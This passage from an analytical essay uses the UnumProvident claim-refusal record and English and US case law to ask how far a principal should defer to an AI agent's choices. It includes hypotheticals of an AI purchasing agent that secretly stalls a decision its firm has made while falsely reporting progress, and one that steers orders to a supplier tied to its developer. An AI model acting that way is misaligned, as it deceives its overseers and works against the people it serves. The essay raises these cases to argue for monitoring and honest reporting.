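Breyer cited Langbein's article on the disability insurer UnumProvident, *Trust Law as Regulatory Law* (2007), for his example of an insurer with a history of biased decisions. In May 1995, according to Consumer Watchdog, a Provident manager told the chief executive that "claim improvement initiatives" could save $30 million to $60 million a year. The phrase could mean catching unfounded claims as well as refusing valid ones. That October, another executive wrote that ERISA cover had enormous advantages in litigation, including the absence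 of jury trials, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Unum Is Faulted for Claim Cutting*.

These memos emerged from lawsuits against the company. One of the best-known plaintiffs, Joan Hangarter, was a self-employed chiropractor. Because she had bought her own policy, she was entitled to a jury, which awarded her about $7.7 million. Her lawyer said the company had refused to treat her as disabled because she could still do her office bookkeeping. The company said it believed she could return to work.

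In late 2002 two national television programmes, *Dateline* and *60 Minutes*, broadcast reports critical of UnumProvident. ThinkAdvisor's *UnumProvident Faces Wave Of Attacks Over Handling Of Claims* (2002) describes the accusation that the company used quotas and other unreasonable methods to stop paying valid claims. UnumProvident denied the accusation.

Maine, Massachusetts and Tennessee then led an examination of the company's disability claims, in which the other 47 states took part (Claims Journal, 2004). The practices that regulators criticised included excessive reliance on in-house medical staff to support refusals (Insurance Journal, *Multi-State, $120M Agreement with UnumProvident Requires Reassessing Claims Back to 1997*, 2004). In *Unum revisited* (2016), Coleman, who writes for claimants' lawyers, quotes a finding that the company often refused claims for lack of "objective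 evidence" although its policies did not require any. California's regulator found that the company had labelled symptoms such as pain and weakness "self-reported" and had then accepted only objective test results as proof.

UnumProvident maintained that the examiners had found "areas of concern" but no violations of law (ThinkAdvisor, *UnumProvident May Reassess 215,000 LTD Claims*, 2004).

An insurer's demand for objective evidence can look sensible in a single file, because some people exaggerate and the insurer may have a good reason to ask for a scan. A reviewer could check the policy's wording and find that it doesn't require such evidence, but would need many files to establish that the company was routinely imposing a condition its customers had never accepted.

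In November 2004 UnumProvident agreed to reassess claims it had refused or closed since the start of 1997, if the claimants asked. Up to 215,000 claims were eligible, including those of nearly 5,000 policyholders in Arizona, according to the Arizona Department of Insurance's *Thousands of Arizonans Eligible for Disability Income Claims Reassessment* (2005). These figures include everyone eligible for reassessment, whether or not the company had wrongly refused their claims. The company also paid the states $15 million.

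The agreement set up a separate unit of experienced staff to reassess the claims, and the lead regulators monitored it. Their *Questions and Answers* explains that they would examine the unit's work at the end and fine the company $145 million if the error rate exceeded 7 per cent, the tolerance then given in a handbook for insurance examiners. The regulators thus accepted that even careful staff would get some claims wrong, though the company still had to correct individual mistakes. Judging the unit by its error rate is pattern review, which differs from a court's task because a judge with one claimant's file cannot calculate an error rate.

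California reached its own settlement with the company in October 2005, adopting the same reassessment process. Claims Journal (2005) reported the company's warning that some of the changes might affect the cost and availability of disability insurance. If it was right, stricter oversight made coverage more expensive or harder to get.

### What court review had caught

Judges had noticed some of this before the regulators settled. In June 2004, Chief Judge Young (2004) ruled on a refused claim in *Radford Trust v. First Unum Life Insurance Company of America*. His opinion listed more than thirty cases in which courts had found that First Unum, one of the group's insurers, had unlawfully refused claims, and it described "a disturbing pattern" of erroneous and arbitrary refusals. An appeals court later reversed his decision on other grounds.

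The courts corrected individual refusals, sometimes in strong terms. Some of the judges on Young's list may have decided the claims afresh, without deferring to the company, so the list does not measure what deferential review alone catches. A judge who found for one claimant could order the company to pay that person, but this did not reopen anyone else's claim. It took regulators, who could examine the company's practices as a whole, to get other claims reopened.

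Insurance Journal's *UnumProvident Fights Recent Allegations* (2002) reports that the company, by contrast, offered the court record as proof of a fair and objective process. In November 2002 it said that courts had ruled in its favour in three out of four cases that reached judgment the year before, and that only a minute fraction of claims led to litigation. The win rate is weak evidence, because where a court reviewed a refusal deferentially, a win for the company meant only that the refusal was reasonable, not that it was right. The rate also left out everyone who settled or never sued.

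Deference can also make relevant evidence harder to find. *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review*, a 2005 article, argues that discretion clauses can hide the kind of abuse seen in the Unum settlement, because a court limited to the file on one claim will not see evidence of wider practices. It proposes that courts treat an insurer's refusal as presumptively void, decide the claim afresh and let claimants search widely for evidence of an actual conflict. This would deal with the missing evidence, but it would take more court time than the *Glenn* majority was willing to accept.

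Langbein argued that the scandal drew attention to a major failing in how the federal courts understood their role in reviewing refusals. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further and said that the company's internal memos showed senior officers relying on the deferential standard to avoid detection and liability. If so, the standard affected the company's decisions as well as how often courts corrected them. A decision-maker that knows how lenient its reviewer is can refuse more claims and still expect to win in court.

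ERISA also favoured the company in ways other than deference. There were no juries, and a claimant who won could generally recover the unpaid benefit but not damages for the harm that the refusal had caused. An insurer that wrongly refused a hundred claims and lost five lawsuits might therefore pay little more than the benefits it already owed those five people, plus its legal costs. Under merits review, insurers would have lost more lawsuits, but refusing valid claims might still have been profitable, so it is difficult to say how much of the episode to blame on deferential review.

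After *Glenn*, courts deciding a single case could consider what others had learned about the insurer. In December 2008 the Second Circuit overturned First Unum's refusal of John McCauley's claim. Anderson Kill's *U.S. Second Circuit rules against First Unum in disability coverage dispute* (2008) reports that the court cited the insurer's "well-documented history" of abusive tactics. The text of the opinion at Health Plan Law shows that this history came from evidence other people had spent years gathering: Young's list of cases, the television reports and Langbein's article.

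### State bans on discretion clauses

Some states responded by banning discretion clauses in insurance contracts, a trend the Ninth Circuit attributed to UnumProvident's conduct. Without a valid clause, the court decides the claim afresh, which is the default under *Firestone*. Because the bans apply to insurance contracts, they may not help employees whose employer pays benefits from its own funds, as Firestone did.

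A claimant's protection also depends on which state's law governs the policy. Brenna Moorhead sued Unum in a federal court in California over disability and life insurance benefits, and argued for merits review. In *Brenna Moorhead v. Unum Life Insurance Company of America* (2026), the judge chose deferential review because Massachusetts law applied, as Bloomberg Law's *Unum Gets Benefits Claim Judged Under Lenient Review Standard* (2026) explains. More than twenty years after the settlement, Unum can still obtain deferential review if the state law governing the policy allows it.

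### Why success rates are a poor guide

Counting claimants' wins under each standard could give a badly misleading picture of how many more succeed when courts decide afresh.

Sean Anderson's *ERISA Benefits Litigation* (2012) looks for statistical associations among the features of federal benefits cases from 2006 to 2010. Long-term disability claims made up over 60 per cent of the cases in five categories, according to the University of Illinois' *Long-term disability claims dominate benefits litigation, study says*, even though fewer private employees belong to disability plans than to other types. This could be because disability insurers refuse more valid claims, because disability is harder to prove, or because the sums are large enough to justify a lawsuit. Under 2 per cent of ERISA disputes of any kind proceed to trial, according to PLANSPONSOR's *ERISA Litigation Landscape Mapped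 by LexisNexis*.

The standard of review changes which disputes reach a judge. Suppose an insurer refuses the same thousand claims under each standard. The numbers below are invented, but the behaviour behind them is plausible.

| | Merits review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who sue | 100 | 20 |
| Claimants who settle and receive payment | 50 | 0 |
| Cases that a court decides | 50 | 20 |
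| Claimants who win in court | 10 | 8 |
| Success rate in court | 20% | 40% |
| Claimants who receive payment in total | 60 | 8 |

Under merits review, more people think it worth suing, and the insurer settles the cases it expects to lose, so the court is left mostly with weak claims. Under deferential review, lawyers take only the most outrageous refusals, and the insurer fights them all. With these assumptions, the claimants' success rate in court is twice as high under deferential review, although far fewer people receive any money. With other assumptions, the rate could be higher under merits review, so success rates alone don't show which standard corrects more mistakes.

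Another weakness of comparing plans with and without discretion clauses is that employers and insurers choose whether to include them. Insurers that expect to refuse many claims may be especially keen to do so. The state bans allow a better comparison, between the change in refusals after a ban and the change over the same period in states without one. The best measure would probably come from having independent examiners decide afresh a random sample of refused claims, including uncontested ones. The UnumProvident reassessment did not quite do this, because claimants had to ask to take part.

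### From refused claims to an agent's choices

The UnumProvident record is good evidence that a decision-maker with a conflict of interest can make many doubtful decisions under deferential review and still win most of the cases that reach judgment. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since other insurers worked under the same legal standard, and Langbein and the regulators wrote about UnumProvident because its conduct had already attracted attention. The record also cannot show how deferential review performs when the decision-maker has no stake in the answer, as may be the case for many AI agents.

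Lawyers and regulators could also guess the direction of any bias before opening a file, because an insurer that pays the claims it decides has an obvious reason to refuse them. An AI agent's bias might come from a commission, its training or text that somebody planted on a web page, and the principal may not know which options the agent favours.

Claimants also knew that the insurer had refused them. Each had a letter to dispute and a lost income as a reason to dispute it, and some went to lawyers, journalists and regulators. The furniture maker would get no such notice if its purchasing agent passed over a better supplier. Its cartons would arrive on time at a slightly higher price, and the losing supplier might never learn why it lost.

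The furniture maker has an advantage over a judge with one claimant's file, because it can examine every order the agent has placed. It can also collect the quotes the agent turned down, if it has the software record them. UnumProvident's regulators needed an examination involving all fifty states to get a comparable view of the company's decisions. But the furniture maker has to start the inquiry itself, since nobody else is likely to ask for one.

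## Arguments for and against giving AI agents the same latitude

Some of the reasons courts have for leaving other people's decisions alone also apply to a firm with a capable AI agent. Nobody seems to have defended exactly the English irrationality standard as a rule for supervising such agents. The arguments for it, and most of the objections, come from the economics of delegation, agency law and company law.

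### Why a principal might hold back

People often delegate a task because somebody else can do it better. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that a principal who picks an agent for its specialised knowledge can never completely check its work. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent chooses suppliers better than the manager does, the manager will usually be wrong when they disagree. A manager who overrides the agent anyway discards the skill the firm was paying for. Kolt also quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a "tautological challenge" in asking humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance.

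Close review also uses up the time that delegation saves. Spending ten minutes on each of 200 orders a week would take the manager more than 33 hours. Kolt notes that even an agent's requests for clarification can be burdensome enough to undermine the value of delegating.

The firm's staff and suppliers benefit from predictability too. If the manager often reverses sensible orders, the production team cannot plan around a delivery until the manager confirms it, and suppliers may charge more to cover the risk of cancellation. Under irrationality review, the manager would let sensible orders stand, so staff and suppliers could rely on them.

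Agency law gives human agents some of this latitude when their decisions are reviewed afterwards. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone before the assistant can ask how. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, so the employer must reimburse the full $150. The legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the employer had consented, which is stricter than a test of irrationality. But the employer cannot refuse to pay merely because they would have chosen a cheaper option.

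The argument for deference depends on the agent being good at the task. Kolt points out that firms may know little about an agent's abilities before they use it, especially in a new setting, and may struggle to judge its work afterwards. The furniture maker would need some evidence of the agent's ability before deferring, such as results from a trial period in which the manager checks every order.

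Irrationality review at least guards against gross incompetence. Kolt thinks incompetence is often the problem with AI agents, whereas traditional agency law focuses more on bad motives. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may do something so odd that even a reviewer less able than the agent can see the mistake.

### The right to intervene and the wisdom of intervening

Someone arguing for the same latitude could claim either that a principal has no right to overrule an agent's rational choice, or that the principal has the right but would usually do better not to use it. Courts defer for both kinds of reason, because a judge has no authority to rewrite a bargain and may know less than the person who made the decision.

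| Why courts hold back | Does this limit a principal's right to intervene? | Does it make restraint wise? |
|---|---|---|
| The parties agreed who would decide | No, because the principal can change the arrangement | Not by itself |
| The decision-maker may protect its own interests | No, because an agent should serve the principal's interests | No |
| The decision-maker has more expertise | No | Yes, on tasks where the agent has a good record |
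| Detailed review is slow and expensive | No | Yes, if checking costs more than the mistakes it would prevent |
| Other people need to rely on the decision | Sometimes, if the agent has already bound the principal | Yes |

Agency law offers almost no support for the first claim, because a principal can give new instructions or revoke the agent's authority without showing that the agent was irrational. This is even clearer for software, which has no contract of its own to enforce against the firm that uses it.

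Other people's rights limit the principal's freedom. Once the purchasing agent has validly accepted a supplier's offer, the furniture maker can cancel only on the terms the contract allows.

Another limit arises if a firm uses AI to exercise a discretion over somebody else, such as setting an employee's bonus. Writing for the Society for Computers and Law in 2023, Tom Whittaker noted that the English cases had not treated computer assistance as relevant to whether a duty of rationality applied. The firm would probably owe the employee a rational decision whoever or whatever made it. It could not then defend an absurd bonus by saying it had deferred to the software, and its manager could not replace a sound figure on a whim.

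Apart from these cases, the argument for deference is about whether restraint is wise, and so are most of the objections.

### The duty of loyalty

English courts let commercial parties such as Standard Bank consider their own interests, because those parties bargained for the discretion. An agent has no such freedom. According to Kolt, the duty of loyalty forbids an agent from taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions, supporting the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A choice could therefore pass a test designed for parties who may act selfishly and still breach an agent's duty of loyalty.

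A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally in another's interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. Under irrationality review, the same investment would pass the outcome limb if it was sound. It would fail the process limb only if the reviewer could show that the trustee's own profit had influenced her, which the beneficiary does not have to prove under fiduciary law.

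One reply is that an AI agent may have less self-interest than a person. Kolt says there is limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue their own interests. But he adds that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, which are not loyal to their users by default.

In Lange's account, the developer has the conflict of interest. He argues that developers owe duties to people who rely on an AI assistant over a long period, but he does not claim that the assistant itself has duties. A developer that earns more when people keep using its assistant has a reason to train the assistant to hold their attention, and correcting particular responses does not remove that reason. The developer of a purchasing agent would have a similar conflict if it took commission from one supplier, although Lange's account may not cover every business tool.

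A better reply is that fiduciary law already combines loyalty with deference. Company directors owe their company loyalty, but courts defer to the directors' honest view of its interests. Separate rules deal with conflicts of interest. As Lange describes them, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible, and otherwise neutralise it so that it does not affect their judgement. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. The furniture maker could likewise refuse to use an agent whose developer takes commissions, then defer to the agent it chooses on routine purchases.

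Kolt mentions a stricter option, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This would help a principal who suspects a conflict but cannot prove it. But it would cost more to operate and depend heavily on the agent's stated reasons.

The loyalty objection is therefore a strong argument against using irrationality review as the only safeguard, but a weaker one against using it for an agent with no apparent conflict of interest. The example of company directors, however, supports deference only by courts. A board can outvote a director however rational the director's view is, and an AI agent's principal is in much the same position as the board.

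### *Saxon Woods* and the director who disagreed with his board

The UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026) concerned a director who thought he knew better than his board. Francesco Costa chaired Spring Media Investments, the holding company of a creative services group. In 2016 the company and its shareholders agreed to work in good faith towards selling the company by the end of 2019. The board left the sale entirely to Costa.

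Costa believed that a later sale would bring in much more money. The trial judge found that, from his point of view, a firm offer of $100 million in late 2019 that the shareholders could accept was almost the worst possible outcome. He kept all but one of his fellow directors out of the process, rebuffed their questions and used delaying tactics. He also gave the board the impression that the company was keeping to the agreement. No sale took place by the end of 2019, and the pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a profitable one.

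The trial judge thought Costa had sincerely tried to serve the company and its investors. He summed up Costa's attitude to them as "they will thank me in the long run" and held that Costa had not breached his duty to promote the company's success. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Costa's appeal.

The case turned on the Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed. Costa's lawyers argued that good faith applied only to a director's thinking, so a sincere belief protected him however he acted on it. Lord Briggs (2026), who gave the judgment, accepted that strict grammar might favour this reading, but held that good faith also governs a director's conduct. A court first accepts the director's business judgement if it is genuine, then decides objectively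 whether the director acted on it loyally. A director who disagrees with the board must tell it so, and must not secretly pursue a different strategy.

Briggs relied partly on older cases and partly on how companies normally work, with the board deciding by majority. He thought Costa's reading would be "a recipe for chaos and paralysis". The court left open whether ignoring the shareholders' agreement was a separate breach of the same duty. It upheld an order that Costa buy the shares of Saxon Woods, which held about 22 per cent of the company, at the shares' value at the end of 2019.

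Before the pandemic, Costa's view that the company should wait was probably within the range of reasonable opinion. A reviewer who considered only the timing of the sale might well have upheld his choice. His breach was hiding what he was doing from the people who had already decided against waiting.

An AI agent could do something similar. Suppose the furniture maker decides to leave a supplier by March, but the agent calculates that June would be cheaper. It stalls the negotiations while reporting that they are on schedule. June may be the better date, but the firm should still overrule the agent because the firm had settled on March. This is partly about the scope of the agent's authority, and Briggs also found that Costa had used his delegated powers against their purpose. If the firm had told the agent only to leave "at a good time", the agent would have discretion over the date, but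 its false reports would still be a reason to intervene.

A principal who defers to an agent's choices therefore needs a separate requirement that the agent report its actions honestly. *Saxon Woods* is useful here because it focuses on conduct, so nobody has to establish whether software can hold a sincere belief. The firm can compare the agent's progress reports with the messages it sent. The analogy is loose, since the court was interpreting a statute about company directors and relied on the board's collective role.

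### Who counts as a reasonable decision-maker

Applying the outcome limb means comparing the agent with somebody. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that judges apply open-ended standards, such as reasonable care, by imagining themselves in the place of the person they are judging. They cannot do this for an AI system. A manager who asks what a reasonable buyer would have done has the same problem if the agent does not decide the way a buyer does.

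Suppose the purchasing agent orders a year's supply of cartons at once because it has found a pattern in paper prices, freight rates and the supplier's past discounts that no buyer in the firm would have noticed. The order could be an excellent decision, or the pattern could be a coincidence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that these systems may confuse correlation with causation, so the manager cannot assume that the pattern is real.

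Whittaker raised the possibility that machine learning might find valid patterns no human could. His SCL article shows that the process limb may not help in such cases, because if nobody can tell how a system reached its decision, a court may have to rely more on the outcome limb. But the outcome limb is least reliable when the result is surprising. A firm with an opaque agent could therefore be unable to tell insight from error using either limb.

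*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a human standard for AI. This has a precedent in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Where regulators can measure performance, as with medical scans, they could start from the human level and raise the minimum over time. The paper also allows for exceptions, such as when specialists are scarce and society might accept a diagnostic system that is slightly less accurate than the average specialist but much quicker.

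These are mostly standards for a system's overall performance. They could help the furniture maker decide whether to use a purchasing agent at all, but they would not show whether the year-long order was reasonable. An agent can do better than human buyers on average and still occasionally make an absurd purchase.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that, under agency law, an agent with special skills must show the care that fits those skills. By analogy, the firm could compare its agent with other capable AI systems, perhaps by giving three of them the same brief. If all three recommended the year-long order, the manager would have some reason to trust it. But the three might share a mistake, because systems trained on overlapping data may adopt similar strategies, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out in discussing financial markets.

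Comparing the result with the principal's aims may be more practical. Cartons that arrive after the stock has run out are useless no matter who ordered them. The manager can assess the year-long order without understanding the pattern, by checking whether the cartons will fit in the warehouse, whether the firm can afford them and how much it would lose if prices fell. These checks would catch many absurd choices, though they would not show whether the agent's price forecast was right.

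This approach also deals with different attitudes to risk. An agent may tolerate risks that its user would not, and both attitudes may be reasonable. A bold purchase would pass irrationality review even if the firm's owners are unusually cautious. The owners could prevent such a purchase by limiting how far ahead the agent may buy, which would be simpler than arguing later about whether it was irrational.

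### How courts and principals find out what happened

Courts can be lenient about decisions partly because they can be demanding about evidence. A claimant has identified the decision and explained what is wrong with it. Each side discloses documents, and witnesses face cross-examination. Whittaker notes that the decision-maker has to explain how and why it reached its decision. If it cannot, the court may conclude that it was "throwing darts at a dart board", as a 2016 case put it.

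A principal may not know there is anything to ask about. Kolt observes that no one can evaluate some of an agent's decisions at the time they are made. For example, a client may be unable to tell whether an investment adviser's choice is sound until much later. Lange describes harms that build up too slowly for the person affected to notice. A user who reads their conversations with an AI assistant one at a time may miss a change over several months that the developer could detect in data from many users. Lange argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern has a duty to look for it. The developer of the purchasing agent may likewise see problems across hundreds of customers that the furniture maker could not find in its own orders.

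Human agents have a legal duty to fill some of these gaps. They must tell the principal what they know, or should know, that the principal would want to hear, and they bear the burden of showing that they disclosed enough. Kolt doubts that this duty transfers easily to AI agents, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. This also makes questioning the agent a poor substitute for cross-examination, since its stated reasons may be plausible but wrong.

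A reviewer also cannot rely on asking the programmers. In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a Singapore court had to establish the state of mind behind a trading program's actions, so it looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the relevant code. According to Whittaker, this approach suited a program that always gave the same output for the same input. A machine-learning system may not do so, and it learns patterns that nobody wrote down. Many people may also have helped build it, and each can explain only a part.

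Principals can investigate decisions in some ways that courts cannot. Besides keeping its own records, the furniture maker can repeat a decision with one detail changed. If the agent switches suppliers when the firm swaps the names on two otherwise identical quotes, something other than price and delivery is affecting its choice. The agent may respond differently each time, so the firm would have to run the test repeatedly to learn much from it.

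The firm could also use a second AI system to monitor the agent. Kolt considers this promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitor may have the same faults as the agent and may lead people to trust the agent too much.

Irrationality review depends on someone choosing to monitor what the agents do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that regulated firms may prefer to monitor as little as possible, because detailed monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem.

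A principal who adopted irrationality review without routine inquiry would often be doing no review at all. But a principal can investigate decisions often while rarely overruling them. The manager might examine 50 orders a month in detail and cancel one only if no sensible buyer could have placed it. This would preserve most of the benefit of the agent's skill, although it would save less time than leaving the agent alone.

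### Decisions that nobody can put right

A court that finds a decision irrational can often repair some of the damage. Mrs Braganza could receive the death benefit that BP had withheld. In *Saxon Woods*, the courts could not restore the lost chance of a sale, but they could order Costa to buy the investor's shares at their earlier value.

An AI agent has no money to compensate its principal, so the furniture maker would have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the developer under whatever contract they had. Kolt argues that the prospect of a penalty would not deter the agent either, because software does not by default value money or freedom. Programming the agent to care about its own resources could make penalties work, but would also give it a conflict of interest.

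Some actions are difficult to reverse however much a firm spends. If the agent sends confidential designs to the wrong supplier, the firm cannot undo the disclosure. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a business owner who honoured prices his AI tools had mistakenly quoted to customers, then kept testing the software to prevent more errors. A firm that had less cash or made a much larger mistake might fail before it could benefit from what it learned.

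One reply is that the principal can review such decisions before they take effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that firms using autonomous systems should restrict what the systems can do by technical means rather than rely on policies for reviewing decisions. The furniture maker's software could block any message containing a confidential design until a manager approves it, while leaving the agent free to choose among carton suppliers. Irrationality review would then apply mainly to mistakes the firm could absorb.

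Approval in advance does not remove the capability gap. A manager who doesn't understand a proposal may approve it automatically or reject it out of nervousness. They might do better to ask for more evidence or have the agent try the plan on a small scale first.

Delay can also do permanent damage. Costa's company lost its chance of a profitable sale because he waited, and a firm that holds every large order for approval may lose the last of the stock to a competitor. When a decision has irreversible consequences, the manager therefore has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from waiting. If waiting is more dangerous, the manager may have good reason to let the agent proceed with a choice the manager would not have made.

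## Models of when a principal should overrule an agent

A principal who doubts an agent's choice can go wrong by letting a bad choice through or by replacing a good one. The principal can use simple arithmetic to work out how strong the doubt should be before intervening. Economists and computer scientists have studied more complicated versions of the problem, in which the agent may want something different from the principal or know something the principal does not.

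### The intervention threshold

Suppose the agent's choice is bad with probability *q*. If it is bad, overriding it saves an amount *L*. If it is good, overriding it loses an amount *G*, because the replacement is worse. Intervening costs *c* either way, in staff time and delay. The average gain from overriding is *qL* − (1 − *q*)*G* − *c*, so the principal should override when

*q* > (*G* + *c*) / (*L* + *G*)

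Suppose replacing a good carton order loses £100 and intervening costs £10. The threshold for overruling the agent then depends on how much the firm saves by stopping a bad order.

| Saving from overriding a bad order | Override if the probability that it is bad exceeds |
|---|---|
| £16 | about 0.95 |
| £100 | 0.55 |
| £1,000 | 0.10 |

A manager who waits until 95 per cent sure of a mistake before intervening is right to do so only if the mistake would cost little more than the intervention. If intervening costs £10 and a bad order would cost £1,000, the manager should sometimes cancel orders that are probably fine. If a bad order would cost less than £10, the manager should never intervene, because intervening costs more than it could save.

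The capability gap affects the threshold too, because the saving depends on how good the manager's replacement is. If half of the manager's replacements for bad orders are just as bad, the average saving halves. The threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.73 for the £100 mistake, but only from 0.10 to 0.18 for the £1,000 mistake. A weaker reviewer should intervene less often, but high stakes can still justify intervening on a modest suspicion.

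The manager can also investigate before deciding. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an order is bad and would cost £1,000. Cancelling it outright would lose £55 on average. But if a £20 phone call can show whether the order is bad, making the call and cancelling only if it is bad gains about £30 on average.

### Why irrationality is not just a high probability of error

Neither limb of the irrationality test measures how likely a choice is to be bad.

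A choice can be rational given what the agent knows and still be almost certainly wrong. For example, an agent might compare every quote and order from the best supplier. If its manager has just heard that the supplier's factory burned down, the manager should cancel the order, even though it was rational.

An irrational choice can also be harmless. An agent that picks whichever supplier comes first in the alphabet fails the process limb, but that supplier may be the cheapest. Cancelling the order could lose money, so the manager would do better to let it stand and correct the agent before the next order.

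The test also has no set way to account for the size of the loss. On the figures above, a 15 per cent chance of a £1,000 mistake justifies intervention, but that chance hardly makes an order irrational by itself. English judges partly make up for this by looking harder at decisions that threaten somebody's livelihood. A principal who applied the test with the same intensity to every decision would intervene too rarely when mistakes are expensive.

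### A purchasing agent with a favourite supplier

Some losses are too small on any single order to justify intervening. Suppose the furniture maker has grown and its agent now places 10,000 orders a year at about £1,000 each. A supplier affiliated with the agent's developer would win 20 per cent of the orders on merit, but the agent gives it 60 per cent. The extra 4,000 orders each cost £30, or 3 per cent, more than the best alternative, so the firm loses £120,000 a year even though each order looks defensible on its own.

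Even a manager who knew all this could struggle to justify cancelling the orders one by one. Two-thirds of the affiliate's orders are overpriced, so the probability that any one of them is overpriced is about 0.67. Suppose that cancelling an overpriced order saves £30, cancelling a fair one loses £30, and each cancellation takes £15 of staff time. Cancelling an order is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is overpriced is above 0.75, so the manager should leave each order alone.

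The manager could instead get a fresh price for every order, but at £15 each this would cost £150,000, more than the firm is losing. Re-pricing only the affiliate's 6,000 orders would cost £90,000, but the manager would already have to suspect the affiliate. The fresh prices would also need to be very accurate to show that a particular order was 3 per cent too expensive.

Re-pricing a random sample of 400 orders would cost only £6,000. About 240 of them would have gone to the affiliate. The average premium on those would be 2 per cent, because a third of the affiliate's orders were fairly priced. Each re-pricing may be wrong, but independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the average over 240 orders has a standard error of about 0.3 per cent. The premium is about six times that, far too large to be due to chance.

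If the estimates were rougher, with errors that had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the premium would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and the manager could easily dismiss it as noise. Restoring the original precision would take sixteen times as many re-pricings and cost £96,000.

A bigger sample does not help if all the re-pricings share a bias. For example, if market prices fell by 2 per cent before the manager checked them, even fairly priced orders would look 2 per cent too expensive. Comparing the affiliate's orders with the other 160 in the sample would remove this error, because it affects both groups. But the comparison would still mislead a manager who undervalued the affiliate's better delivery record. It would also fail if another copy of the purchasing agent did the re-pricing and favoured the same supplier.

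If the sample reveals a problem, the firm can change the agent's instructions or replace the agent. One such change could save up to £120,000 a year, even though reversing the orders individually was not worthwhile.

### Limiting an agent to a range

The furniture maker might also keep the agent and narrow its discretion. Economists call choosing the right limits the delegation problem. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a version in which the principal cannot reward the agent with payments and can only restrict the decisions it may take. This version suits software, which is not motivated by payments by default.

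The economist Bengt Holmström began this line of research. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) explains that in his model only the agent knows the facts that determine the best decision. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions in advance, expecting the agent to pick its favourite.

Suppose the furniture maker will need between 8,000 and 12,000 cartons next month, with every number in that range equally likely. The agent can predict the number exactly, but its developer earns a commission on volume, so the agent prefers to order 1,000 too many. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the error, so missing by 2,000 cartons is four times as bad as missing by 1,000.

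| Rule | What the agent orders | Average harm (1 = missing by 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 more than the firm needs | 1.00 |
| Fixed order | 10,000 every time | 1.33 |
| Upper limit of 11,000 | 1,000 more than the firm needs, but never above 11,000 | 0.67 |

The upper limit works best because it restrains the agent's bias without discarding all of its knowledge. The firm runs short if it needs 12,000 cartons, but the limit takes effect whenever the firm needs more than 10,000, and in those cases it needs 11,000 on average.

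A range caps the damage from an agent's bias, but the agent remains biased within it. If the firm needs 9,000 cartons, the agent still orders 10,000, which the range permits.

The best limit depends on how biased the agent is. If the agent prefers to order 500 too many, the limit rises to 11,500. If it prefers to order 2,000 too many, the limit falls to 10,000, and the agent orders 10,000 whatever it predicts, so the firm might as well make the decision itself. An agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should therefore have more discretion, which economists call the "ally principle."

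A reviewer who overturns only irrational orders also confines the agent to a range, but the width of that range depends on how much reasonable buyers disagree, whereas in the delegation problem it depends on the agent's bias and the value of its knowledge. An order for 12,000 cartons could be reasonable, yet the furniture maker does better to forbid this agent to place it. This is a good reason to give an agent with a known conflict of interest less latitude than irrationality review would.

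*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the principal may do better to leave gaps in the range. For example, an agent that reacts too weakly to changes in demand will keep ordering about 10,000 cartons. If the firm permits only orders of 9,000 or 11,000, the agent has to commit to a low or a high forecast. Armstrong and Vickers note that when a single range is not best, the ally principle can also fail, and a better-aligned agent may deserve less discretion.

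Armstrong and Vickers also studied a principal who can assess the project an agent proposes but cannot see the alternatives. Their example is a regulator that reviews company mergers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one merger would raise a firm's profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, while another would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 3. If the regulator permits any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the more profitable one, for a total gain of 6. If the regulator permits only mergers that do not harm consumers, the firm has to propose the other, for a total gain of 8.

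Under the stricter rule, the regulator blocks the first merger even if it is the only one available, and loses the gain of 6. But the example shows that forbidding acceptable choices can lead an agent to make better ones. Armstrong and Vickers draw the same lesson for chief executives, who they say should not generally approve every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. Likewise, a manager who lets every defensible order through may get few excellent ones.

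The conclusion changes if the agent has to work to find projects. The principal may then permit some projects that are bad for it, because the prospect of approval encourages the agent to search. A purchasing agent probably doesn't need this encouragement, but its developer might.

All these limits depend on knowing something about the agent's bias. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows how the bias varies with circumstances but is uncertain about the circumstances themselves. This principal does best by guaranteeing the agent a set of default actions and randomising how much further discretion it gets. The furniture maker may be worse off than this principal, because it may not know which way its agent is biased until it has examined a sample of orders.

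### The right to overrule and the knowledge to use it

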